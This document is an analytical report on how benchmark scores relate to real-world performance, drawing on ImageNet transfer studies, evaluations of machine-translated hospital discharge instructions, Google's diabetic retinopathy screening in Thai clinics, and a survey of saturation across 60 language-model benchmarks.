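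On four of the six tasks, ten more points on ImageNet brought half a point or less. Comparing only good models lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is unchanged, so the correlations alone would be weak evidence. But it shouldn't flatten the slope in the same way. With the weakest models included, the relation looked much stronger, so the early progress on ImageNet carried over to these tasks.

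EuroSAT was saturated, because every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on it. Saturation doesn't explain the results on the cassava leaves. In a public contest on that dataset, three quite different models scored between 88.8% and 89.5%, but combining them raised the score to 91.3%. Extra data and more varied training pictures also helped on the eye photographs, while a deeper ImageNet model did not.

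Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the pictures matters most. When they ran the same procedure on CIFAR-10, which comes from the web, ImageNet accuracy again predicted the results well. If a large model is trained on enough web pictures, its training data will include something similar to any web benchmark, but not necessarily to a microscope slide. Their results with CLIP, a model trained on a much broader collection of web pictures and captions, only partly fit this explanation. One large version beat all the ImageNet models on four of the six datasets, and a version that takes larger images as input did better still. More web data can therefore help with pictures from elsewhere, even where a model design that scores better on ImageNet does not.

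### The gaps in 2026

All 66 of Guo's models misclassified the same 3.8% of ImageNet's validation pictures and 7.3% of ImageNetV2's. Wrong labels explain most of these failures in both sets. Excluding those failures, the shares are roughly 1.5% and 2.4%, so the new photographs still include a larger share that every model misclassifies. These models trained only on ImageNet's labels, and larger models may do better.

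Volkov and colleagues tested newer systems on ImageNet's own pictures. For 410 of these, the only valid label refers to a toy, a drawing or some other imitation of an object. EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, is 9.8 points less accurate on these 410 than on single-label pictures in general. EVA-02's accuracy drops by 4.2 points and GPT-5.4's by only 2.3, which is within the margin of error. Despite its larger drop than GPT-5.4's, EVA-02 is still the most accurate of the three on the imitations, at 87.3%.

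Cropping the pictures has a larger effect. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each picture tightly around the object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, and that of Gemma 4, a general-purpose model from Google, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Some loss is inevitable, because many of the crops are small or show objects in the background, but EVA-02 also lost its 16-point lead over Gemma 4 once the surroundings were removed.

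### Which inferences held

ImageNet scores reliably showed which of two clearly different models would do better on similar photographs. BLEU was less reliable for comparing the best translation systems. The ImageNet contest also identified the major advance of the period, since the neural networks that won it went on to improve results on many other image tasks.

The scores were less trustworthy. A model with 83% accuracy on one set of Flickr photographs had 72% on another, and the claim that machines had overtaken people relied on a single annotator and five guesses per picture. Human reviewers found fewer clear mistakes in the better models that Beyer and colleagues compared, so late gains on ImageNet were partly real. But some of the gains came from models learning how ImageNet's labellers behaved, and even real improvements often did little to help people diagnose leaf diseases or classify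 skin lesions.

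## Machine translation in hospitals: discharge instructions and clinical conversations

Hospital staff usually give departing patients discharge instructions, a written sheet listing the diagnosis, medicines, any follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back. The US Census Bureau estimates that about 25 million people in the US speak English less than "very well". Some physicians use Google Translate to translate the sheet for these patients, although the physicians can't read the result. Several research groups have checked such translations for errors that could harm a patient, which standard translation benchmarks don't measure.

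### Google Translate in the emergency department

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 647 sentences through Google Translate, taken from 100 sets of instructions that emergency clinicians had written in their own words. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English. Clinicians then judged whether each sentence had kept its content and, if not, how much harm the error could do.

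Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested the system on 20 common instructions in seven languages. To judge the translations, 20 native speakers with no background in health care or translation read each one and explained in English what it meant.

| Language | Accurate, 2019 | Potential for significant harm, 2019 | Accurate, 2021 |
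|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 2% | 94% |
| Tagalog | – | – | 90% |
| Korean | – | – | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81% | 8% | 81.7% |
| Vietnamese | – | – | 77.5% |
| Farsi | – | – | 67.5% |
| Armenian | – | – | 55% |

The two studies agree closely on Spanish and Chinese, even though one relied on translators and clinicians and the other on members of the public. The Armenian figure is less certain, because it comes from two volunteers and has a 95% interval of 38% to 71%.

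Of the sentences Google Translate got wrong in 2019, 28% in Spanish and 40% in Chinese could have caused significant harm. The 50 potentially harmful Chinese translations could have affected up to half of the 100 patients. Khoong and colleagues deliberately included many medication changes, so an ordinary set of instructions might be somewhat safer.

Taira and colleagues give examples of dangerous errors but did not count them. In an Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. A Chinese translation replaced Coumadin, a blood thinner, with soybean, so a warning to stop taking the drug became a warning to stop eating soybeans. The second error is probably more dangerous, because patients would recognize the first as a mistake but might follow the second and keep taking Coumadin.

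### Newer systems and professional translators

Neither study included human translations, so neither could show whether a professional would have done better. Martos, Fields and colleagues made that comparison in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), using 34 real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators scored both versions in sections of 30 to 80 words, without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of translations with a "clinically impactful" error, meaning one that could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

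| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine did about as well as the professionals. The difference for whole instructions, 8 of 34 against 4 of 34, was not significant, but the sample was small. Martos and colleagues also decided in advance that the machine could trail by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The Spanish translations met this standard for adequacy and severity of errors, narrowly missed it for meaning, and failed it for fluency. In the other three languages, the machine was clearly worse on every measure.

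The professionals also made surprisingly many errors, with a clinically impactful error in more than half of their Chinese instructions. Either hospital translations are often faulty or the definition of such an error is broad, since it includes an unintelligible word that might delay a call to a cardiologist. The broad definition and the length of the sections also help explain why the Chinese results look so much worse here than in 2019.

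The hospital's language staff compared Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, with a large language model on two instructions per language and preferred Azure. The hospital's informatics leaders also feared that a language model would invent content.

Other researchers have tested language models, though often without comparing their output with human translations. HealthDay (2024) describes one study that made this comparison, using 20 standardised children's instructions. Google Translate and ChatGPT (running on GPT-4) performed about as well as professional services in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

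For *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two medical interpreters rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations of 100 real instructions. The average scores on every measure were between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. Only one translation scored low enough to trigger a review, because of its word for "concussion", and the reviewers accepted it. Claude was clearly good at this task, but the rating scale was effectively saturated, so it could not show whether a professional would have done better.

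Kong, Fernandez and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Google Translate in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both translated at least 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately but did less well in Russian. GPT-4 was generally more accurate, especially in Chinese and Russian. The potential for clinical harm was at most 6%. Khoong worked on this study too, so the rise in Chinese accuracy from 81% in 2019 probably reflects better systems more than more lenient judging.

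*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* covers Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Medical translators found no harmful errors in GPT-4's output and rated it above Google Translate in Albanian. However, the test used only four instructions, which the researchers wrote themselves.

These studies suggest that machine translations of instructions are nearly as good as professional ones in Spanish and, at least for standard texts, in Portuguese. In Chinese, language models have improved on Google Translate. Professional translations into Chinese were much better than machine translations in the Seattle study, but that study tested a different kind of system. In Somali and Haitian Creole, machine translations were much worse than professional ones. The language models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so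 current ones are probably better, but it is unclear how much better they are in Somali.

### What a test set leaves out

In one instruction that Khoong and colleagues tested, a clinician told a patient to "hold" a kidney medicine until talking to their kidney doctor. In a hospital, to hold a medicine means to stop taking it. Google Translate translated "hold" as "keep" in Spanish and "keep taking" in Chinese. Clinicians rated both errors life-threatening.

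This mistake would barely change the score on a general benchmark. BLEU would count a few fewer matches, and MQM would penalise it no more than a major error in a football report. Martos and colleagues give similar examples of serious one-word errors. An instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food to the stomach, became an instruction to check a test tube, which raters judged could harm a patient. A warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which they judged could impair care.

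Benchmark texts are also usually cleaner than hospital notes. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain", and Google Translate translated the typo literally, as a spot on the back. Someone reading the English would recognize the mistake. Of the sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, Google Translate got 20% wrong in Spanish and 41% wrong in Chinese, compared with 8% and 19% of all sentences. After Khoong and colleagues adjusted for other features of the text, only these mistakes were associated with inaccurate translation.

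Translations of sentences with abbreviations were only slightly less accurate than average, although one Chinese translation turned "ED", for emergency department, into "education department". Carreras Tartak and colleagues also used instructions that clinicians had written freely, so their results suggest that language models translate such text better, at least into Spanish.

Some failures happen outside the translation model. When Taira and colleagues first prepared their Farsi worksheet, the software laid out the text from left to right instead of right to left, and the first volunteer couldn't read it. A physician who doesn't read Farsi might have given that page to a patient.

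An accurate translation can also be too difficult for its reader. According to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, some researchers want to test whether patients who have read the instructions can identify the safe course of action. Clinical studies seldom measure this directly. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) came closer by having family caregivers rate translations alongside linguists and clinicians. Taira and colleagues' volunteers were all fluent in English and had lived in the United States for an average of 23 years, so recent immigrants would probably have understood less.

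### Can physicians detect a harmful translation?

A physician who doesn't read Chinese can't correct machine-translated discharge instructions as a professional translator could, and can only decide whether to give them to the patient. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of helping with that decision. The study recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese, 31% of whom used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month.

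The physicians saw 28 English sentences with their Chinese translations and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first did this without help. Then 30 of them repeated the task with a quality estimate, based on a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Each translation was labeled as consistent with the source, keeping most of the meaning, or keeping only some of it. The other 35 repeated the task with a back-translation, made by running the Chinese output through Google Translate again to produce English.

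Three bilingual physicians had established which translations were adequate and how dangerous the errors were. Mehandru and colleagues chose error-prone sentences on purpose, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. They scored each physician by confidence-weighted accuracy:

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (±c/5)

S is the number of sentences and c is the physician's confidence in a decision, from 1 to 5. The sign is positive for a right decision and negative for a wrong one. A mistake made with a confidence of 5 therefore subtracts a full point, and one made with a confidence of 1 subtracts 0.2.

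With quality estimates, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently out of a possible 100. It rose only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, but they worked much better for the most dangerous errors. The table shows how often physicians made the right decision on some of the riskier sentences.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
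| Epilepsy and three medicines for it | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | moderate | 80% | 23% |

The quality estimates were often falsely reassuring. Of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk, only two received the lowest quality label, and two received the highest. COMET is trained on general ratings of translation quality, so it isn't specifically trained to penalize a wrong dose more than an awkward phrase.

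A back-translation lets the physician see what has gone wrong and apply medical knowledge to it. It is still an unreliable check, because the second translation can introduce its own error or hide one from the first. Its advantage may also come partly from making physicians more suspicious of all translations. Those who used it were worse at recognising adequate translations, and someone who rejected every sentence would catch every harmful error. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

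Even with help, the physicians' scores were low. The experiment was also artificial, since they were asked to ignore legal concerns and assume an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

Users' trust is a poor guide to which tool is safer. Physicians who had used the quality estimates rated their confidence in using them at work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those who had used back-translation, although the physicians with quality estimates had missed more harmful errors. In an earlier experiment that Mehandru and colleagues describe, people booking a hotel room in a foreign language became much more confident when they saw back-translations, but the translations did not improve.

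The wider public appears to lean towards distrusting machine translation. Zouhar and colleagues see the contrast between that distrust and claims of human parity as a sign that benchmarks are too easy and miss important errors. The hospital studies support the second claim. But people who can't check a translation have to judge the technology by the failures they notice or hear about, and some of those may come from older systems. In a 2019 university announcement by Kurtzman, Khoong said she thought many clinicians underestimated Google Translate.

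### Spoken conversations

Studies of written instructions are a weak guide to how well machine translation works in a spoken consultation. The system first has to recognise speech, which adds errors, as the WMT25 results showed. It also has to keep pace with the speakers, and nobody can review a sentence before the patient hears it.

In a conversation, unlike with a printed sheet, clinicians can check understanding by asking patients to repeat the instructions in their own words, a method called teach-back. With a human interpreter, this often exposes a misunderstanding. If a machine also translates the patient's answer, the second translation could mask an error in the first, as a back-translation can.

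US rules require health providers to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that a qualified interpreter conveys everything without additions or omissions, preserves the speaker's tone and emotion, and follows professional ethics, including confidentiality. It is unclear whether software could qualify. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI.

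### The US rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health care law of 2010, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly all American hospitals and clinics. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new regulations under it in May 2024. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

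- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Almost any discharge sheet with a diagnosis and a list of medicines meets at least one of these conditions. The regulation sets no deadline for the review. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* describes a duty to review the translation "as soon as practicable". That wording might let a hospital hand out a machine translation in an urgent case and correct it later, but the regulation's text contains no such exception.

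HHS justified the rule partly by its reading of the research. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the department as finding that all studies showed error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That claim was too sweeping even in 2024, since Khoong and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that clinicians could use Google Translate to supplement English instructions. The claim fits the evidence on Armenian and Somali much better than the evidence on Spanish.

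The review requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to the online code. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) carried a notice in June that the other provisions remained in force.

Three days later HHS changed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an older law that also protects patients with limited English. The regulations now prohibit only intentional discrimination, not practices that merely have unequal effects. This could make it harder to use Title VI against a hospital that neglects translation, but the department's announcement doesn't mention any change to the review rule under Section 1557.

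### The case for use despite errors

Comparing a machine with a professional translator makes sense only if the patient could have had the professional's translation. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals can sometimes get a translation within two hours, but it more often takes days. By then the patient is at home. Carreras Tartak and colleagues report that most patients who prefer a language other than English still receive their instructions in English. Khoong considered Google Translate "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all".

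Her study's figures allow a rough test of that claim. Let A be the number of accurate sentences and H the number of potentially harmful ones. If an accurate sentence does the patient an amount of good b, and a harmful one an amount of damage h, then a machine translation is better than nothing when:

A × b > H × h, or equivalently h / b < A / H

The last column of the table is therefore the break-even point. The Spanish translations do more good than harm as long as the damage from a harmful sentence is less than 40 times the benefit of an accurate one.

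| Sentences | Accurate (A) | Potentially harmful (H) | A / H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, all | 594 | 15 | 40 |
| Spanish, about medicines | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| Chinese, all | 522 | 50 | 10 |
| Chinese, about medicines | 61 | 13 | 5 |

The case for using machine translation looks strong for most Spanish instructions. It is much weaker for Chinese instructions about medicines, because the harm from taking a drug that the doctor wanted the patient to stop could easily be more than five times the benefit of one clear sentence. The calculation gives harmless errors a value of zero and assumes that the patient has no other way to understand the instructions. If someone has already explained them orally, both the benefit and the danger are smaller.

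The researchers differ mainly over that oral explanation. Taira and colleagues found almost the same error rates for Spanish and Chinese as Khoong did, but advised against relying on Google Translate. They wanted clinicians to give patients the English sheet, go through it with an interpreter and use teach-back. They noted that most American hospitals can reach interpreters by telephone, even if they can't get a written translation. But *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* lists too little use of interpreters among the causes of worse care for these patients. A patient who goes home with an English sheet may also forget what the interpreter said about doses and dates.

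The two approaches are compatible. Khoong and colleagues recommended giving patients the English text alongside the machine translation, with a warning about possible errors, and having them read the translation while someone explains it aloud. They also advised clinicians to check their spelling and avoid jargon, colloquial phrases and complicated grammar. These precautions take little effort and address several causes of error the researchers had found.

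Azure AI Translator made a clinically impactful error in 92% of the sections it translated into Somali, so a patient who followed the Somali instructions could be worse off than one who asked a relative to read the English. Human review would catch many of these errors, but a hospital that has to rely on machine translation for Somali is unlikely to have a Somali translator to check it.

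## Retinal screening in Thai clinics: a near-ceiling image classifier put to use

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness, which early detection and treatment can often prevent, so most guidelines recommend yearly screening. Thailand has too few specialists to do this easily. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, it has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of the specialists practise in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 km from a provincial hospital.

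Google built an image classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. Its researchers tested it on previously collected photographs in 2016 and later studied how nurses in Thai clinics used it. As with machine translation in hospitals, the test scores measured only some of the factors that affected patients.

### The scores of 2016

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a system to decide whether a photograph showed "referable" disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling in the central retina. Patients at that stage need more than a yearly check. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven eye doctors.

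For each photograph the system computes a number between 0 and 1, and its developers choose the threshold above which the result counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random diseased photograph gets a higher number than a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

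The two test sets were EyePACS-1, with 9,963 photographs from routine screening, and Messidor-2, with 1,748 from three French hospitals. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and the majority view became the label. The table gives results at a low threshold suited to screening and at a higher one that produces fewer false alarms.

| Photographs | AUC | Screening threshold: sensitivity / specificity | Strict threshold: sensitivity / specificity |
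|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1, gradable only | 0.991 | 97.5% / 93.4% | 90.3% / 98.1% |
| Messidor-2, gradable only | 0.990 | 96.1% / 93.9% | 87.0% / 98.5% |
| EyePACS-1, ungradable ones included | 0.974 | 96.7% / 84.0% | 90.7% / 93.8% |

The first two AUC figures are close to the ceiling, but the benchmarks weren't saturated, because other systems were far behind. On Messidor-2, two earlier programs had reached sensitivities of 96.8% and 93.8%, but with specificities of only 59.4% and 72.2%.

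The labels also limit what the last few points of a score can show. All eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the EyePACS-1 photographs that the majority considered referable. A system that disagrees with the majority on a borderline case may be wrong, or may have detected something most of the doctors missed.

### Leaving out the bad photographs

The headline results exclude photographs that the ophthalmologists found too poor to grade fully. EyePACS-1 had 1,158 of these, about 12% of the set, but Messidor-2 was unusually clean and had only 3. A quarter of the training photographs that doctors had checked for quality were not fully gradable, and *Replication study* (2018) cites a similar estimate for a public collection of EyePACS photographs.

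A screening service can't leave these patients out, because someone still has to check their eyes. Gulshan and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, shown in the table's last row, in which the system was supposed to flag ungradable photographs as well as diseased ones. At the screening threshold, specificity fell by more than nine percentage points. The published rates imply that the system flagged about 14% of photographs in the first analysis and 32% in the second.

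Excluding poor photographs also makes accuracy an incomplete measure, because a system can raise its score by rejecting more of the difficult cases. Judging such a system requires knowing both its accuracy on the photographs it grades and the share it grades. A later test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's own screening programme again included only gradable ones.

### Eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, a Google researcher, describes eight months of regular visits in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai.

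Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and checked the pictures themselves. Most felt able to tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was. They emailed an ophthalmologist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks, and usually had the results one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and typically got an answer within days. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the whole process could take up to 10 weeks.

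The new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic. Nurses hoped to learn from it and to cite its results when doctors dismissed the nurses' assessments. It often sped up their work. Beede told the magazine about one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

But the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in badly lit rooms. Rejecting photographs with blurred or dark areas is a sensible precaution, because those areas can hide the features needed for a diagnosis. But the rejections frustrated the nurses, especially when they could see no disease in the photograph, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures.

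Under the study's original rules, each rejection meant that the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That could mean losing a day's work or travelling a long way without a car. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of worries about this hardship.

The system also relied on remote servers to process photographs, so a slow internet connection held up the queue. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours. Connection problems also forced some patients to reschedule.

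The researchers fixed part of this without changing the classifier. They revised the rules so that eye specialists would review ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records and refer only patients who needed it.

### What a better test could have found

A better test set could have predicted the rejections. The researchers could have collected every photograph taken at a few clinics over several weeks, whatever its quality, and reported both the share the system graded and its accuracy. Such a test would also have covered the cameras in use. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists cameras in the Thai programme with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. The test would have revealed a distribution shift like those in the ImageNet studies, but someone would still have had to visit the clinics to learn that the lighting was part of the cause.

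Rejections can matter more than classification errors. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 8% of whom have referable disease, with one photograph each and refers everyone whose photograph the system rejects. The table uses the 2016 screening accuracy from EyePACS-1 and assumes that disease is as common among patients with rejected photographs as among the rest.

| Scenario | Rejected photograph | Disease detected | False alarm | Total referrals |
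|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% rejected, 2016 accuracy | 210 | 62 | 48 | 320 |
| 21% rejected, perfect accuracy | 210 | 63 | 0 | 273 |
| 12% rejected, 2016 accuracy | 120 | 69 | 53 | 242 |

Perfect accuracy on gradable photographs would avoid 47 referrals. Cutting the rejection rate to the level in EyePACS-1 would avoid 78, even without more accurate diagnosis. About 17 of the 210 patients with rejected photographs would have referable disease, so referring some of them is useful. In practice, clinics photograph both eyes, and disease may be more common among patients whose photographs are poor.

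A test set could have shown how many referrals the original rule would cause, but not how much a referral would burden a patient, whether the patient would go, or that nurses would steer people away from the study. Stored photographs also couldn't reveal a slow connection. A timed trial in a few clinics would have exposed that quickly, but such a trial measures the whole service, from taking the photograph to treating the patient, and the classifier is only one part of it.

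According to the MIT Technology Review article, American and European approval rules at the time focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require that a system improve patients' outcomes. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor whose company develops a competing system, questioned how useful it is to compare a system's accuracy with that of specialists, since doctors often disagree. He wanted clinics to discuss uncertain cases instead of having a system reject them, which is close to what the amended rules allowed.

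### The system was accurate in the clinics too

The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's accuracy. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its recommendation immediately, and regional retina specialists then checked every photograph as a safeguard. Separately, a panel of specialists established the correct diagnoses used to judge both the system and the regional specialists. The table shows the results for vision-threatening disease, with 95% intervals in brackets.

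| | System | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% (93.0–96.2) | 93.5% (91.7–95.0) |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |

The system detected significantly more of the disease than the specialists did (p = 0.024), with about the same specificity. Its sensitivity was lower than the 97.5% reported in 2016, but the figures are not comparable because the Thai study counted only more advanced retinopathy and swelling of the central retina. The high scores on the 2016 test sets had correctly indicated that the system could diagnose the disease. It could also do so on photographs from ordinary clinics, around the time nurses were struggling with rejected images and slow connections.

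The study has limits. It excluded patients already diagnosed with severe disease and those whose eyes the nurses couldn't photograph, and Google helped fund it. It also didn't test what would happen if the system worked alone, because specialists checked every photograph. However, the comparison may understate the system's advantage, since the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists (Yuan and Lee, 2022, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*).

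The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for eye disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. A country with 200 retinal specialists would struggle to examine that share of everyone with diabetes. Yuan and Lee similarly argue that even accurate screening can't help patients if the health system has no specialist care to offer them. They call several expected benefits "implied but unproven", including that more patients would follow up a referral if they received it immediately.

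### Scale and outcomes by 2026

In 2024 Google licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand. By February 2025 clinics around the world had used it for more than 600,000 screenings, according to Jackie Wang (2025), Google's director for Thailand. The partners aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, 1 million of them in Thailand. Perceptra, the Thai partner, says over 6 million people in the country have diabetes, so the plan would cover fewer than 2% of them in an average year.

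AI screening in Thailand may grow much faster than that. In November 2026 the health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that aims to extend AI retinal screening from 2 million people to 4 million, according to the Thai news site Sanook (2026). The announcement doesn't identify the system, so it may not be Google's.

The number of screenings is a poor measure of patients' health. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) noted in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that researchers had published little on how such systems perform in clinical use. They examined about 1% of the photographs from the system's use at Aravind Eye Hospital, which is a way to keep checking accuracy after a trial ends.

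The best recent evidence on what happens to patients comes from a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Half received AI-supported screening and half received standard screening. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the others, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). This supports one of the benefits that Yuan and Lee had called unproven, though not necessarily for Google's system, and higher attendance does not establish that more patients kept their sight.

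The trial also shows how much a service can lose after a correct diagnosis, since nearly two thirds of the patients with referable disease in the AI group did not see a specialist in that time. For a rough idea of how the stages combine, multiply them:

share of diseased patients who reach a specialist = share screened × sensitivity × share who attend

If 60% of people with diabetes are screened (Thailand's target), the classifier detects 91.4% of cases (its sensitivity in the Thai study), and 35.9% of referred patients attend (the rate in Tanzania), then 19.7% of patients who need a specialist would see one. Perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 21.5%, while doubling attendance would raise it to 39.4%. The figures come from different countries and different stages of the disease, so the result isn't an estimate for Thailand. But once a classifier is this accurate, getting more patients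 to a specialist depends mostly on screening more people and increasing attendance.

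## Sixty benchmarks compared: what delays saturation and how to evaluate after it

The benchmarks discussed so far are well-known cases from two fields, so they can't show how common saturation is or what delays it. Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 text benchmarks for language models, including WMT and FLORES-101, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming, law and medicine. Most came from model developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, and these benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, authorship and other properties.

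By the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them in the highest band. However, the index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has an index of 0.92 and is saturated in the full sense. Its five best systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of five problems. LiveBench has a higher index, 0.99, but its leaders scored only about 79%. By the paper's own definition LiveBench had stagnated, so fewer than 29 benchmarks were near their ceiling.

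### What seemed to delay saturation

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 24 months, over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated |
| Size | a few dozen to several hundred thousand items | larger tests less saturated |
| Access to test data | 56 public, 4 private | no meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 fixed-choice, 31 open-ended | no meaningful difference |
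| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | multilingual tests less saturated, but also younger |
| Authorship | experts, crowd workers, programs | expert-made tests less saturated at similar ages |

The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that included all the properties. That model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, though with only 60 benchmarks and so many properties, some of the fit may be chance. The sample may also hide part of the effect, because it omits tests that developers had abandoned as too easy before 2022. Even if the trend is real, it could have several causes, including tuning, leaked test items and better models.

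Test size was the other consistent predictor, but the index is itself calculated partly from test size. In the first section's example, with scores of 92% and 90%, raising the number of items from 1,000 to 100,000 would lower the index from 0.93 to 0.46. This doesn't fully explain the result, since a version of the index that ignores size ranks the benchmarks similarly (a correlation of 0.88). A fairer check would compare test size with the raw gap between the leading scores. Whatever the survey found, a larger test can detect smaller differences, which follows from basic statistics.

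The finding on private test data is the weakest. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the most favourable count possible, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would have given a non-significant p-value of 0.11. Akhtar and colleagues also compared index values, which can reveal a little more than counts, but they go too far in using these data to reject the idea that privacy helps. As with the 2018 parity claim, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of equality. Bloomz's memorised FLORES translations show that public test data can inflate a score.

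The comparison of answer formats is better balanced because the groups are similar in size and age. Even so, the groups are so small that a difference of less than about 36 percentage points in the share of benchmarks that are saturated would usually go undetected.

Having experts write the questions looks like a more promising way to delay saturation. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, two sets of reasoning problems, remained unsaturated despite years of use. But that may be because experts write harder questions, and the groups of benchmarks also differed in age. MATH-500 counts as expert-made too, yet it is one of the most saturated tests in the sample.

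### An earlier survey of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied how record scores changed over time instead of how close the leaders were at one moment. They collected results for 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, then sorted 1,079 record curves by shape. The record kept rising in 460 of them, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and barely moved for a long time before jumping in 241.

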